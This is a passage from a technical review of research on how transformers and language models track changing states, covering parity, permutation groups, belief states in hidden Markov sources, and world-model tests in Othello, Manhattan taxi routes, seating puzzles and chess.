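Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, found a way to teach transformers to give a final state without writing out the intermediate ones. The tasks were counters with various moduli and rearrangements of three objects, over 15 to 25 updates. Four-layer transformers trained only on final states failed, but they learned the tasks easily when the training data also included the intermediate states as a chain of thought. Tsilivis and colleagues then removed the written states one at a time as training continued, starting with the earliest, until the model had to give the final state with no written steps. Many runs succeeded on random inputs, so the transformers could represent a solution that they had not learned from final states alone.

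Such a model does not need to move each written step into its own layer. Runs succeeded with 4 layers for 25 updates, and sometimes with only 1, so the final solutions must process many updates in parallel. Tsilivis and colleagues also compared networks of different shapes with about the same number of weights, on a counter modulo 7 with 25 updates. Extra width helped more than extra depth, and networks with 25 layers, enough to give each update its own layer, did poorly. This comparison is weaker evidence of parallel processing than the one-layer successes, because deep, narrow networks may be harder to train regardless of the solution they would use.

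The shallower solutions were less reliable. Models that wrote out every state did almost as well on inputs biased towards unusual totals as on ordinary random inputs. As Tsilivis and colleagues removed the written states, accuracy on the biased inputs fell step by step, even in runs that stayed accurate on random ones. Training had replaced a procedure that worked on nearly any input with one that worked on typical inputs. Adding layers reduced this problem for parity but not for counters modulo 3 and 5.

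The transformers also learned counters modulo 11 and 13 this way less often than the larger counters modulo 14, 15 and 16. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that this is because a counter modulo 14 can run as two smaller counters side by side, one modulo 2 and one modulo 7, whereas a counter with a prime modulus can't be split. They prove that a transformer with logarithmic depth can use such a split to save width. The explanation doesn't fit 16, which is a power of a single prime and so can't be split this way either, and their bound gives it a larger width than 13. A counter modulo 16 breaks down into a cascade of four counters modulo 2, which might make it easier to learn, but the experiments don't test this.

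They also prove that the method can work on a task believed to be hard to learn directly. The model must compute the parity of some of the bits in a string without being told which bits count. A simplified one-layer transformer first learns from written partial parities and then, as these disappear, learns to give the answer directly for every input. In the proof, the network has a built-in function that distinguishes odd numbers from even ones. Tsilivis and colleagues think this is the main reason the solution in the proof works on all inputs while their trained models do not.

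### Why parity is hard to learn

Transformers can express parity, so the difficulty of parity must lie in training. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) traces it to sensitivity. The sensitivity of a yes/no function at a given input is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped on their own, and average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs of the same length. Parity has the highest possible average sensitivity, *n* for inputs of *n* bits, because flipping any bit always changes the answer. For majority, which asks whether more than half the bits are 1, the average grows only like √*n*, because flipping one bit changes the answer only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal. A function that returns the first bit has an average sensitivity of 1.

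As in Hahn's earlier result, changing one of *n* bits usually shifts what attention computes by only about 1/*n*, so later calculations have to magnify the difference for the answer to change. Large weights can do this, and so can layer normalization, a standard step that divides each vector by the spread of its entries and therefore enlarges small differences when that spread is close to zero. Hahn and Rofin prove that, for parity, either the weights or the magnification from layer normalization must grow as inputs get longer.

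Magnification by a tiny spread is fragile. A slight random change to the weights usually makes the spread larger, so the magnification falls and the network loses most of its sensitivity. The main theorem considers a transformer that answers +1 or −1 and measures how much its output changes, as an average squared difference, after such a change to the weights. However small the change, on long enough inputs the difference is at least about

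(average sensitivity) / *n*

minus a term that shrinks as the network's vectors get wider. For parity the ratio is 1, as large an error as a model would make by always answering 0, halfway between the two options. For majority and the first bit, the ratio goes to zero and the theorem implies no such fragility.

Training adjusts a network's weights a little at a time to lower the loss, a measure of error. A solution for parity is a sharp minimum, meaning that small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply. Random starting weights are unlikely to be near it, and the loss at surrounding settings gives little indication of where it is. Even a network very close to an exact solution will fail once inputs are long enough, which would explain why transformers rarely generalize to longer strings on parity.

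Hahn and Rofin checked the prediction by training transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits. For parity, the minima became sharper as the strings got longer. For the other functions, the minima were far flatter and changed little with length. On 25-bit strings, the loss for parity dropped suddenly as sharpness rose steeply. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites a later study by Vasudeva and colleagues, which included functions with more than two possible outputs and found that lower sensitivity went with flatter minima.

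The theorem describes the loss landscape around a solution in the limit of long inputs, and doesn't prove that training will fail to reach one. It also covers only transformers in which every position can attend to every other, unlike those in most language models. Liu and colleagues' transformers learned parity at length 100 when trained with the correct state as a label at every position. Those labels may have helped by including easier versions of the task, since the state after three symbols has a sensitivity of only three. Without them, Ebrahimi and colleagues' transformer failed at length 20.

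Writing out the states removes the difficulty, because each new state depends only on the previous one and the next symbol. Hahn and Rofin prove that, for any automaton, sensitivity then stays bounded at every step. They found that with the states written out, the minima for parity stayed flat even on strings of about 300 bits.

Sensitivity and circuit complexity identify different obstacles. In any group, changing a single update changes the combined result, so addition modulo 60 is as sensitive to its inputs as A5 is, although only A5 is thought to be beyond constant-depth transformers. Sensitivity also doesn't explain the errors in the one-bit memory, where only the symbols since the latest write affect the answer. At a fixed rate of writes, the average number of these symbols stays bounded however long the sequence gets.

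## Looking inside models that track state

To find out which candidate solution a model uses, Li and colleagues examined the activations of transformers that had learned to compose permutations, looking for the traces each solution would leave.

Li and colleagues used two families of openly available language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, in several sizes. Most of the experiments started from Pythia-160M, which has 160 million weights in 12 layers and had already learned to predict ordinary text. They then trained it further, or fine-tuned it, on synthetic data. They generated a million sequences of 100 permutations and kept a tenth for the analysis. The model had to give the current arrangement after every permutation. One version of the task used S5 and the other used S3, the group of rearrangements of three objects. Unlike S5, S3 is solvable, and tracking it takes only a parity check and a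 count modulo 3.

### Reading activations and replacing them

Li and colleagues trained two linear probes for each layer. One predicted the current arrangement from the model's vector at that layer, and the other predicted whether the arrangement was even or odd. If the first probe fails in layer 3 and succeeds in layer 6, the arrangement becomes linearly readable somewhere between those layers.

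A probe may find information that the model never uses, so they also used activation patching. They took a "clean" sequence and made a "corrupted" copy that differs only in its first permutation, which changes the final arrangement. They then ran the model on the corrupted copy, replacing one layer's vectors at the first *t* positions with those from the clean run. If the answer switches to the clean one, the model was still using those positions for the effect of the first permutation. If the answer stays the same, that effect had already moved to later positions.

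To score each patch, they compare the log-probabilities of the two answers. LD is the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer, and the score is

NLD = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

For example, if LD is 8 in the clean run, −8 in the corrupted run and 4 after patching, the score is 12/16, or 0.75. A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean answer, and 0 means it had no effect.

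### The trace that each solution leaves

Suppose a model composes eight permutations with an associative scan, running one round per layer. After the first layer, the model calculates the final answer from positions 2, 4, 6 and 8, each of which holds the combined effect of two permutations. Restoring position 1 alone then does nothing, so the patch has to reach position 2. The required length doubles with each layer, so the patch has to reach position 4 after the second layer and position 8 after the third.

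In a step-by-step solution, the number of positions that must be restored grows by only one per layer. In a constant-depth solution, restoring the first position is enough until some fixed layer, after which only the final position matters.

| Solution | Positions to restore in layer *l* | States that a probe can read in layer *l* |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | *l* | *l* of *T* |
| Associative scan | 2^*l* | 2^*l* of *T* |
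| Constant depth | 1 up to a fixed layer, then all *T* | All *T* from a fixed layer on |
| Parity check, then scan | 2^*l*, but all *T* for the parity after the early layers | 2^*l* of *T*, with the parity readable everywhere from an early layer on |

The last row has a middle region with scores of about one half because, once the early layers have computed the parity, restoring a few early positions can no longer change it. If the clean and corrupted arrangements have the same parity, patching works as it does for the plain scan. If their parities differ, the patch can restore the rest of the answer but leaves the parity wrong. The scores average over many sequences, which include both cases.

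### Two mechanisms

On both S3 and S5, the trained models fell into two groups, one matching the associative scan and the other matching a parity check followed by a scan. Models that differed only in the order of their training examples could end up in different groups. The two tools gave the same classification for every model.

The two stages of the parity-first models are clear on S3. Around the second layer, a probe for the final arrangement gives the right answer a probability of about one third, which is what knowing only the parity would allow, since three of the six arrangements are even and three are odd. Near the top of the network, the six arrangements form a triangular prism in activation space. One direction separates even from odd, and the arrangements form three clusters at right angles to it, so parity and cluster together identify the arrangement. Which arrangements share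 a cluster varies from model to model. Li and colleagues suspect that the second stage relies partly on heuristics or memorized cases, and they describe it as brittle.

Attention patterns show the same division. Li and colleagues scored each head by the share of sequence lengths at which it attends significantly more to odd permutations than to even ones. The highest score in the parity-first models was 90% on S3 and 84% on S5, while no head in the plain scan models scored above 6%. Attention in the scan models forms a rough tree, in which the gaps between linked positions widen from layer to layer. When Li and colleagues set single vectors to zero, every position mattered in the early layers, but only widely spaced ones mattered in later layers.

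They found neither step-by-step simulation nor a constant-depth solution. The lack of step-by-step simulation is unsurprising, since Pythia-160M has far too few layers to process 100 permutations at one per layer. The result for S3 is more informative, because a constant-depth solution was available and the models didn't learn it.

Li and colleagues also warn that their signatures are necessary but not sufficient, so a model could show the signature of a scan while doing something more complicated. An MIT news article, *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025), describes the result less carefully, quoting Li as saying that "transformers perform simulation by associative scan". The experiments support that claim only as a description of how transformers behave after training on this task.

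### Chance, architecture and earlier training

The two mechanisms differ most on long sequences. Li and colleagues measured the sequence length at which a model's accuracy falls below 98%. In scan models, accuracy on the parity and on the full arrangement drops below this threshold at the same length, while parity-first models stay accurate on the parity for longer than on the arrangement. Scan models usually stayed accurate on longer sequences than parity-first models, and they learned faster and reached a lower final error.

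This difference appears early in training. Li and colleagues trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 permutations of each sequence, then on the first 25, 50 and 100. After the stage with 25, all five were perfect at that length, but only the two that later became scan models could already handle 50. The other three became parity-first models.

Which mechanism a model learned depended more on its architecture and pretraining than on its size. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two mechanisms, whether or not they were pretrained on text. Pythia models tended to learn the scan if they were pretrained and the parity check if they started from random weights.

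Training a model on an intermediate task first can influence which algorithm it learns. Models that first learn to predict only the parity go on to learn the parity-first algorithm, even pretrained Pythia models, which otherwise tend to learn the scan. Another task had the opposite effect. Li and colleagues used a topic model to generate documents out of the six S3 symbols, in which each document draws mostly on a few topics and each topic mostly on certain symbols. Models that started from random weights and first learned to predict the next symbol in these documents always went on to learn the scan. Documents of purely random symbols had no such effect. The topic documents contain no information about how permutations combine, so it is unclear why they lead models to the scan.

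MIT reports that the researchers expect similar results from fine-tuning larger models such as GPT-4.1, because size made little difference in their tests. This is a guess, since such models are far outside the range they tested. The guess is also about fine-tuned models, and Li and colleagues leave open whether language models use the same mechanisms for situations described in ordinary language.

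### Boxes in pretrained models

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, looked for step-by-step tracking in language models without training them on the task. They mainly studied CodeLlama-13B and checked some results on Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-2-2B. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, then gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2". It ends with "Box 1 contains the", and the model has to fill in the contents.

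Tang and colleagues trained two sets of probes on the vector at the last word. One set predicted which box holds each object, and the other predicted only whether each object is in the box that the question mentions. For objects that appear in the text, the first set stayed below 30% accuracy (chance is about 12%), while the second came close to 90% (chance is 50%). The probes could therefore read the contents of the box in question from the vector, but could not reliably read the contents of all seven boxes.

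Tang and colleagues also looked for earlier contents of the queried box in earlier layers, as one would expect if the model applied the instructions one after another, layer by layer. They found no such order, and probes at the words of each instruction didn't reveal the updated contents either. They conclude that the model gathers the relevant objects in parallel once the question specifies the box.

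This method has a weakness in how it handles "remove". The models seem to tag the removed object in a way that suppresses it as an answer everywhere, instead of detaching it from one box. The object could then stay suppressed even where it belongs in the answer. Tang and colleagues used the tag to predict failures that existing tests had missed. They confirmed these failures and partly fixed them by cancelling the tag.

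Their result differs from that of Li and colleagues, whose models combined updates layer by layer. Tang and colleagues suspect that the wording of the task explains the difference, because every instruction names the object it affects. The model therefore has no updates to compose, just as it would have none in a coin story that names the odd coin at every trade. The box test is good evidence that pretrained models use a parallel shortcut where one is available, but it can't show what they do when every update depends on the one before.

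### Beliefs about a hidden state

In permutation tasks, the updates determine the state exactly, but in other text a reader can often only infer the state. A hidden Markov model is a simple source of such text. It moves at random between hidden states and emits a token with each move. An observer who sees only the tokens can at best keep a belief, which is a probability for each hidden state.

Bayes' rule gives the update. Write the belief as a row of probabilities η, and let the entry in row *i* and column *j* of the matrix T^(x) be the probability of moving from state *i* to state *j* while emitting token *x*. After the observer sees *x*, the new belief is

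η′ = η T^(x) / (η T^(x) **1**)

where **1** is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to one.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a source that repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. It has three hidden states, according to which part of the pattern comes next. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point has these beliefs:

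| Tokens seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is the random bit | Chance that the next token is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The chance that the next token is 1 is the same after "1, 0" as after "0, 1", but the observer's beliefs differ. If a 1 does follow, an observer who saw "0, 1" knows that the token after it will be 0, while one who saw "1, 0" knows only that it will be random. A model that kept only its prediction for the next token would lose this information.

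Each token turns one belief into exactly one other, so the beliefs are themselves the states of an automaton, though not always a finite one. With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about the hidden state. The beliefs that can occur form a geometric figure in this triangle, and Shai and colleagues predicted that the same figure would appear in the activations of a transformer that had learned to predict the source.

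Their main test used a source called Mess3, which stays in its current state 90% of the time and emits the most likely token for its new state 85% of the time. The infinitely many possible beliefs about its state form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. Shai and colleagues trained a small four-layer transformer on sequences of up to ten tokens, then fitted a linear map from its 64-number activation vectors to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations closely reproduced the fractal. The match held on inputs left out of the fit, and it improved gradually during training. When they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the map sent every activation to the centre of the triangle, so the fit alone does not create the pattern.

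Mess3 is a weak test in one respect, because its beliefs and its next-token probabilities are linear functions of each other. Any model that predicts the next token well therefore comes close to encoding the fractal. Shai and colleagues added a source that emits two random bits and then a third that depends on both, which gives 36 beliefs, many with identical next-token predictions. Distances between activations matched distances between beliefs far better (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) than distances between predictions (0.31). But this held only when they joined the vectors from all the layers, since no single layer contained the full geometry of the beliefs.

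They also acknowledge that they found the beliefs without testing whether the model computes them by Bayesian updating.

### How attention changes the figure

Bayes' rule updates beliefs one token at a time, while attention combines all the tokens at once. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) studies how a one-layer transformer reconciles the two on Mess3. After the attention step, the activations already form a fractal, but it differs from the one formed by the correct beliefs.

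They explain it with a restricted form of updating in which each token contributes separately:

belief at position *d* ≈ π + Σ_s [P(state at *d* | token at *s*) − π]

Here π is the belief before any token. Each term is the correction that one earlier token would justify on its own, so attention can compute all the terms in parallel. The influence of a token *n* places back shrinks by the factor (1 − 3*x*)^*n*, where *x* is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. The attention weights on earlier tokens fall off in the same way.

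With *x* = 0.15 and a favoured token that appears 60% of the time, which are settings from one of their experiments, the two methods separate during a run of identical tokens:

| Identical tokens in a row | Belief in the matching state, Bayes' rule | Belief in the matching state, separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

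Under Bayes' rule, another identical token changes the estimate little once the observer is nearly sure. A sum of separate corrections can't account for this, so it overshoots. In the trained transformer, the feedforward network then corrects the estimate at each position separately. Piotrowski and colleagues predicted the attention weights and most of the vectors in detail, but they don't fully explain this last step. Their formula also fits less well when the favoured token appears much more than 60% of the time.

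The theory also made a correct prediction about sources with *x* greater than 1/3. For these sources, the factor 1 − 3*x* is negative, so a token that counts as evidence for a state at one step counts against it at the next. Attention weights cannot be negative, and a transformer with one attention head did poorly. A transformer with two heads pushing in opposite directions recovered the right figure.

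Separate corrections work here because a token's influence fades quickly in Mess3. At *x* = 0.15, a token ten places back has about 0.25% of the influence of the latest one. In S5, the first swap matters as much as the last, and its effect on the result depends on every swap in between. Representing beliefs well for a source like Mess3 is therefore little evidence that a model could track the five rooms.

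### Beliefs in language models

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for the same figures in six open language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They gave each model 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov source and nothing else, so it had to work out both the source and its current state from the prompt. Predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes could read the correct beliefs with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99 across 40 sources. The researchers had chosen these sources partly because the models predict them well.

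They then inserted either the right belief or an unrelated one into the part of the activations that the probes had identified. Predictions stayed about as good as before with the right belief and became much worse with an unrelated one. The models therefore use this part of their activations to predict.

It is less clear that they update a belief from one letter to the next. Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a method that is given the source's statistics but uses only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues acknowledge that a heuristic based on recent letters could reach this accuracy. They found signs that the middle layers contain more information than the output reflects. But if old letters matter little, a summary of recent ones will also resemble the correct belief.

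### Testing the tools on a known truth

If a model really moves between a few internal states, we should be able to recover those states and the rule for moving between them from its activations. Abdullah X, an independent researcher, tested this in *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) by training 15 small transformers on sources where the right answer is known. Each source had four hidden states and the same rule for moving between them, but the tokens revealed the current state clearly, moderately or hardly at all. Every model came close to the best possible predictions.

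The method sorts a model's activations into four clusters, matches each cluster to a hidden state, and counts how often the model goes from one cluster to another. The table gives the distance between these frequencies and the true probabilities, where 0 is a perfect match. The shuffled column gives the same distance after the cluster labels are shuffled.

| How clearly tokens reveal the state | Trained model | Untrained model | Shuffled labels |
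|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Hardly | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the top row, a transformer with random weights gives almost the same result as the trained model, so that result is little evidence that training helped. The untrained model's activations still reflect the tokens it has just read, and the state can be inferred from those tokens. Training clearly added something only in the middle row.

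Probes for the belief had the same problem. They recovered the belief from the trained models with an R² of 0.93 in the clearest case, but they did about as well on untrained models, and a probe given only the last four tokens matched or beat both. This weakens any argument that rests on a high probe score alone. Shai and colleagues partly guard against this problem, since the figure in their model sharpened during training.

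X ran a better test by replacing a model's activation with one from another sequence, in either the same recovered state or a different one. When tokens revealed the state clearly, an activation from a different state changed the output far more than one from the same state, by an extra 0.227 on the same distance scale. This difference fell to 0.072 when tokens were moderately revealing and to 0.002 when they revealed little. The models predicted almost perfectly in all three cases, so good prediction doesn't require four distinct internal states. When tokens reveal little, a model can predict well with a smooth belief that barely changes.

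The study is small, and it gave the clustering method the true number of states. X also replaced the design and main results of the first version, from May 2026. It added the comparison with an untrained model for the recovered transitions only after the planned runs. But that comparison is simple and would be worth making in any study of this kind.

Failed probes need as much care as successful ones, because a model can contain information in a form that the probe can't use. In some of Li and colleagues' scan models, a linear probe on the last layer can read the full arrangement but not whether it is even or odd, even though the first determines the second. Tang and colleagues' models may likewise contain a map of the boxes that a linear probe can't read. Researchers faced this problem when they looked for board positions in models trained on the game Othello.

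Patching provides stronger evidence because it shows that the model's answer depends on what the researchers replaced, but only for the inputs they tried. Li and colleagues' main patching test follows the effect of the first permutation through sequences of a fixed length, and even their scan models lost accuracy soon after sequences grew longer than the 100 permutations used in training. Too few layers may not be the reason, because a scan that uses one layer per round could handle 4,096 permutations in 12 layers. The clean trace of a scan at length 100 did not show at what length the model would stop working.

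## Tests for world models in games, navigation and physics

Researchers have looked for world models in domains where they know the true state and rules exactly, such as board games, street maps and planetary orbits. The results seem to conflict, partly because the tests rest on different definitions of a world model.

### Three positions and their definitions

Bender and Koller define meaning as a link between words and something outside language, so even a model that reconstructed every board position from lists of moves would not refute their argument.

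Andreas, who had worked on the question with Li and Nye in 2021, uses a weaker standard. In his lecture, he describes the state of the world as an "information state", which contains the things a text has mentioned, their properties and their relations, and omits whatever the text leaves open. Each sentence updates it. If the text says only that Janet gives Jack a top, the updated state includes the facts that Jack has it and Janet doesn't. On this view, a model represents the situation if a simple probe can read such facts from its activations and the model uses them.

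In texts about pouring and mixing coloured liquids, probes recovered the full state of about 75% of the beakers, but a baseline that assumes no beaker ever changes is right 63% of the time. Andreas thinks the probes probably find something close to a record, for each object, of the latest statements about it and what they imply. A model could build such a record without a rule that turns each state into the next.

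Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) require that rule in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*. Their world model computes each hidden state from the previous one and an action, as an automaton does, but the number of states need not be finite. They argue cautiously that next-token training may be the wrong objective for learning such a model, because it rewards plausible text and does not force the represented states to stay consistent. They accept that language models represent some states internally.

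Alaswad and colleagues ran an experiment with a game called FLUX, whose rules they wrote in ordinary language. Language models that played from the text won about 11% of the time, while agents trained by reinforcement learning won about 79%. But the researchers had first turned the rules into a simulator and trained the agents directly on its states. The result shows that being given the state helps, but it does little to explain why the language models lacked it.

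They also argue that errors compound. If each step is right 99% of the time, the chance of getting 100 steps right is 37%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects them. It applies equally to a world model that runs its rule 100 times without feedback.

A theorem counts against the strongest version of the claim about objectives. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model recovers an automaton if and only if, after every valid sequence, it allows all the valid next tokens and no others. Perfect next-token prediction would therefore be enough to recover the automaton. It remains open how much we can conclude from prediction that is very good but imperfect, or that researchers have checked only on familiar sequences.

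### The board inside Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly show which colour is on each square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves. Each move was one of 60 tokens, because four of the board's 64 squares start occupied, and the model was given no information about the rules or the layout of the board. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 110,000 tournament games. On new games, the first version's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time and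 the second's 5.17%. To test whether the model had memorized games, they removed from the training data every game that began with one particular opening move, which is a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still only 0.02%.

Their linear probes, which classified each square as "black", "white" or "empty", were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than on an untrained network. Small nonlinear probes had an error rate of 1.7% in the seventh layer, against 26% on an untrained network. X's belief probes had failed the same comparison with an untrained network.

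They then altered the activations until the probe read a board with one disc flipped, and checked whether the model's predictions matched the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. Memorization can't easily explain that result, because no legal game contains those positions.

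Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe could read the board after all. The model records whether a disc belongs to the current player ("mine") or the opponent ("yours"), not whether it is black or white. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right on 99.6% of squares, while one for the colours was right on only 75%. Either description can be converted into the other if we know whose turn it is, but a linear probe can't do the conversion, because "mine" and "yours" swap across the whole board every turn, just as the light switch changes state with every flip. The earlier linear probes failed because they looked for colours.

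The new description also made the board easier to edit. Adding one fixed direction to the activations, such as the one for "mine" on a given square, changed the predicted moves as reliably as the earlier method. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) later trained seven language models, including Llama-2 and Mistral, on the game. They report recovering the board layout without supervision, with up to 99% accuracy.

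Nanda and colleagues note that Othello-GPT would need 60 layers to update the board move by move, but it has only eight. Researchers who analyzed the network's internals in 2024 concluded that it probably tracks the state of the game using many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board, which they called a "bag of heuristics". They could not rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm.

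One such rule might be that if a player has just played at C3, and D3 and E3 are occupied, D3 now belongs to that player. The rule is right when E3 already holds one of the player's discs. It can be wrong when D3 and E3 both belong to the opponent and F3 is empty, so other rules would have to correct it.

Nanda and colleagues had already found signs that the model's board representation does not explain everything the model does. From about the middle of a game, the network often computes the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the whole board becomes readable. This happens more often towards the end, when most empty squares are legal moves anyway. But editing the board representation still changed the model's moves in the second half of games, so the model was still using it.

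An Othello game has at most 60 moves, so the impossibility theorem doesn't apply. Eight layers are deep enough for a scan with one layer per round, since six rounds cover 64 moves. Width is a much bigger problem. The board can be filled in up to 3^64, or about 3 × 10^30, ways, and the combined effect of several moves has no obvious short description, because the discs that a move flips depend on the discs already there. A wide, shallow network can apply many local rules in parallel, so we should expect it to learn roughly a bag of local rules.

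The local rules therefore don't refute the claim that Othello-GPT has a world model. Its activations encode the board state, and it uses that state to choose moves, which satisfies Andreas's definition. The definition that Alaswad and colleagues use also requires a rule that turns each board state into the next, and nobody has found one in the network.

### Same state, same continuations

Vafa and colleagues test a model only through the sequences it allows, so their method doesn't depend on finding the right probe. It is based on a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s. If two histories lead an automaton to the same state, the same continuations are valid after both. If they lead to different states and the automaton has no redundant states, some continuation is valid after only one of the histories.

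A small game shows how this works. Players drop discs into two columns, each with room for two discs, until both are full. A history is a list of column numbers. The histories "1" and "2" lead to different states, but no single move distinguishes them:

| Continuation | After "1" | After "2" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Valid | Valid |
| 2 | Valid | Valid |
| 1, 2 | Valid | Valid |
| 2, 1 | Valid | Valid |
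| 2, 2 | Valid | Column 2 overflows |
| 1, 2, 2 | Valid | Column 2 overflows |
| 2, 1, 2 | Valid | Column 2 overflows |

The last three continuations are the shortest ones that separate the first state from the second, in the sense that each becomes invalid after "2" only at its final move. Vafa and colleagues call this set the Myhill–Nerode boundary. They use it to define two properties:

- **Compression** means treating two histories that reach the same state alike. After "1, 2" and "2, 1", each column has one disc, so a model should allow the same continuations.
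- **Distinction** means treating histories that reach different states differently. Its recall is the share of the true boundary that the model also allows after the first history and rejects after the second. Its precision is the share of the model's own boundary that really does separate the two states.

A model that ignores the board and always allows every column compresses perfectly, because it treats all histories alike, but its recall is zero. It can still score very well when tested on single moves. In a version with seven columns of 1,000 rows, no column is full in 99.3% of the possible states, so any move is valid in those states. A model that treated every history as a separate state would distinguish well but compress poorly.

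### Routes, games and seating plans

The main test used simulated taxi routes through Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point and a destination, followed by directions such as "north" or "southeast". The routes were shortest paths, shortest paths with street lengths randomly changed to imitate traffic, or random walks. Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on each kind of route, then applied the same tests to the two original Othello models.

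Nearly 100% of the next turns chosen by the three taxi models were legal, and a linear probe could read the current intersection with 91% to 99% accuracy. The model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new pairs of endpoints. The new tests gave less evidence that the models had learned the city's layout. The last column shows how many routes or games stayed valid when each step had a 10% chance of replacing the model's choice with a random legal one.

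| Training data | Compression | Distinction, precision | Distinction, recall | Valid with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Taxi, routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Othello, tournament games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

They also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk model's routes. Some of its streets were labelled northwest but ran east, and others would have had to pass over the streets in between. A map drawn from correct routes with errors added at the model's error rate was much closer to the real one, so the model's mistakes were not just occasional slips in following a correct map.

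A model can have a low compression score and still be consistent most of the time, because one failed continuation is enough to fail a pair of histories. The researchers sampled up to 30 continuations for each pair, and a continuation failed if the model gave any of its steps a probability of less than 1% after the second history. If failures were independent, a score of 0.50 would mean that about 98% of the individual continuations passed.

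Tournament games pose a further problem for the compression test, because the opening moves contain information about the players. A good predictor of human play could use this information even when two openings lead to the same board. It might give a move a probability of 2% after one opening and 0.5% after the other, and so fail the test even if it tracks the board correctly. The detour test avoids this problem because it checks whether moves are legal, and only 5% of the tournament model's games stayed valid. The original results already showed a clear gap between the two Othello models, with 5.17% illegal moves for the tournament model against 0.01% for the other, and probe errors of 9.4% against 1.7%, although Vafa and colleagues claim that earlier measures showed the models performing similarly.

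The third test gave language models, including GPT-4 and Llama-3, puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of arrangements consistent with the statements so far. "Ann is in seat 1" leaves two possible arrangements, and adding "Ben sits next to Cara" rules out neither, so a consistent model should accept the same further statements with or without the second statement.

GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. The researchers sampled five further statements per case and counted the case as a failure if any answer was inconsistent. If the failures were independent, a score of 0.21 would mean that GPT-4 answered consistently on about 73% of individual statements. The article's text says that no model exceeded 40% on compression, but its table gives 53% for Qwen 1.5 110B. All these models are now old,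 so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

### Chess against an adversary

In these tests, the results depend on the 1% threshold for what counts as allowed. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the threshold by checking only whether a model's top choice is legal. They call a model sound if its top choice is legal after every legal sequence of moves. One counterexample proves a model unsound, so they built an adversary to look for one.

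Researchers trained 24 chess models with 12 layers each, using six datasets and four training methods. An adversary then played White against each model, always choosing the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to any single illegal reply. None of the models was sound, meaning that none always replied legally, although those trained on the largest datasets had chosen legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time on ordinary test games.

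The adversary forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a next-token model trained on 10 million random games, but in only about 38% against one trained on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. These games started from openings in each model's own training data. When Balogh and Jelasity replaced those openings with 60 random legal moves, the success rate against the Lichess model rose to 86%. The 38% figure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against the taxi and Othello results, in which random data gave the more reliable models. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a model trained on sensible play gives most of its probability to a few good moves, which keeps the game in familiar positions and hides the gaps in what the model has learned.

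Many of the models also became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the longest in the training data. Balogh and Jelasity think this suggests that the models don't use an abstract board independent of the game's length. Another possible cause is that the models had never seen the later position encodings, as in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

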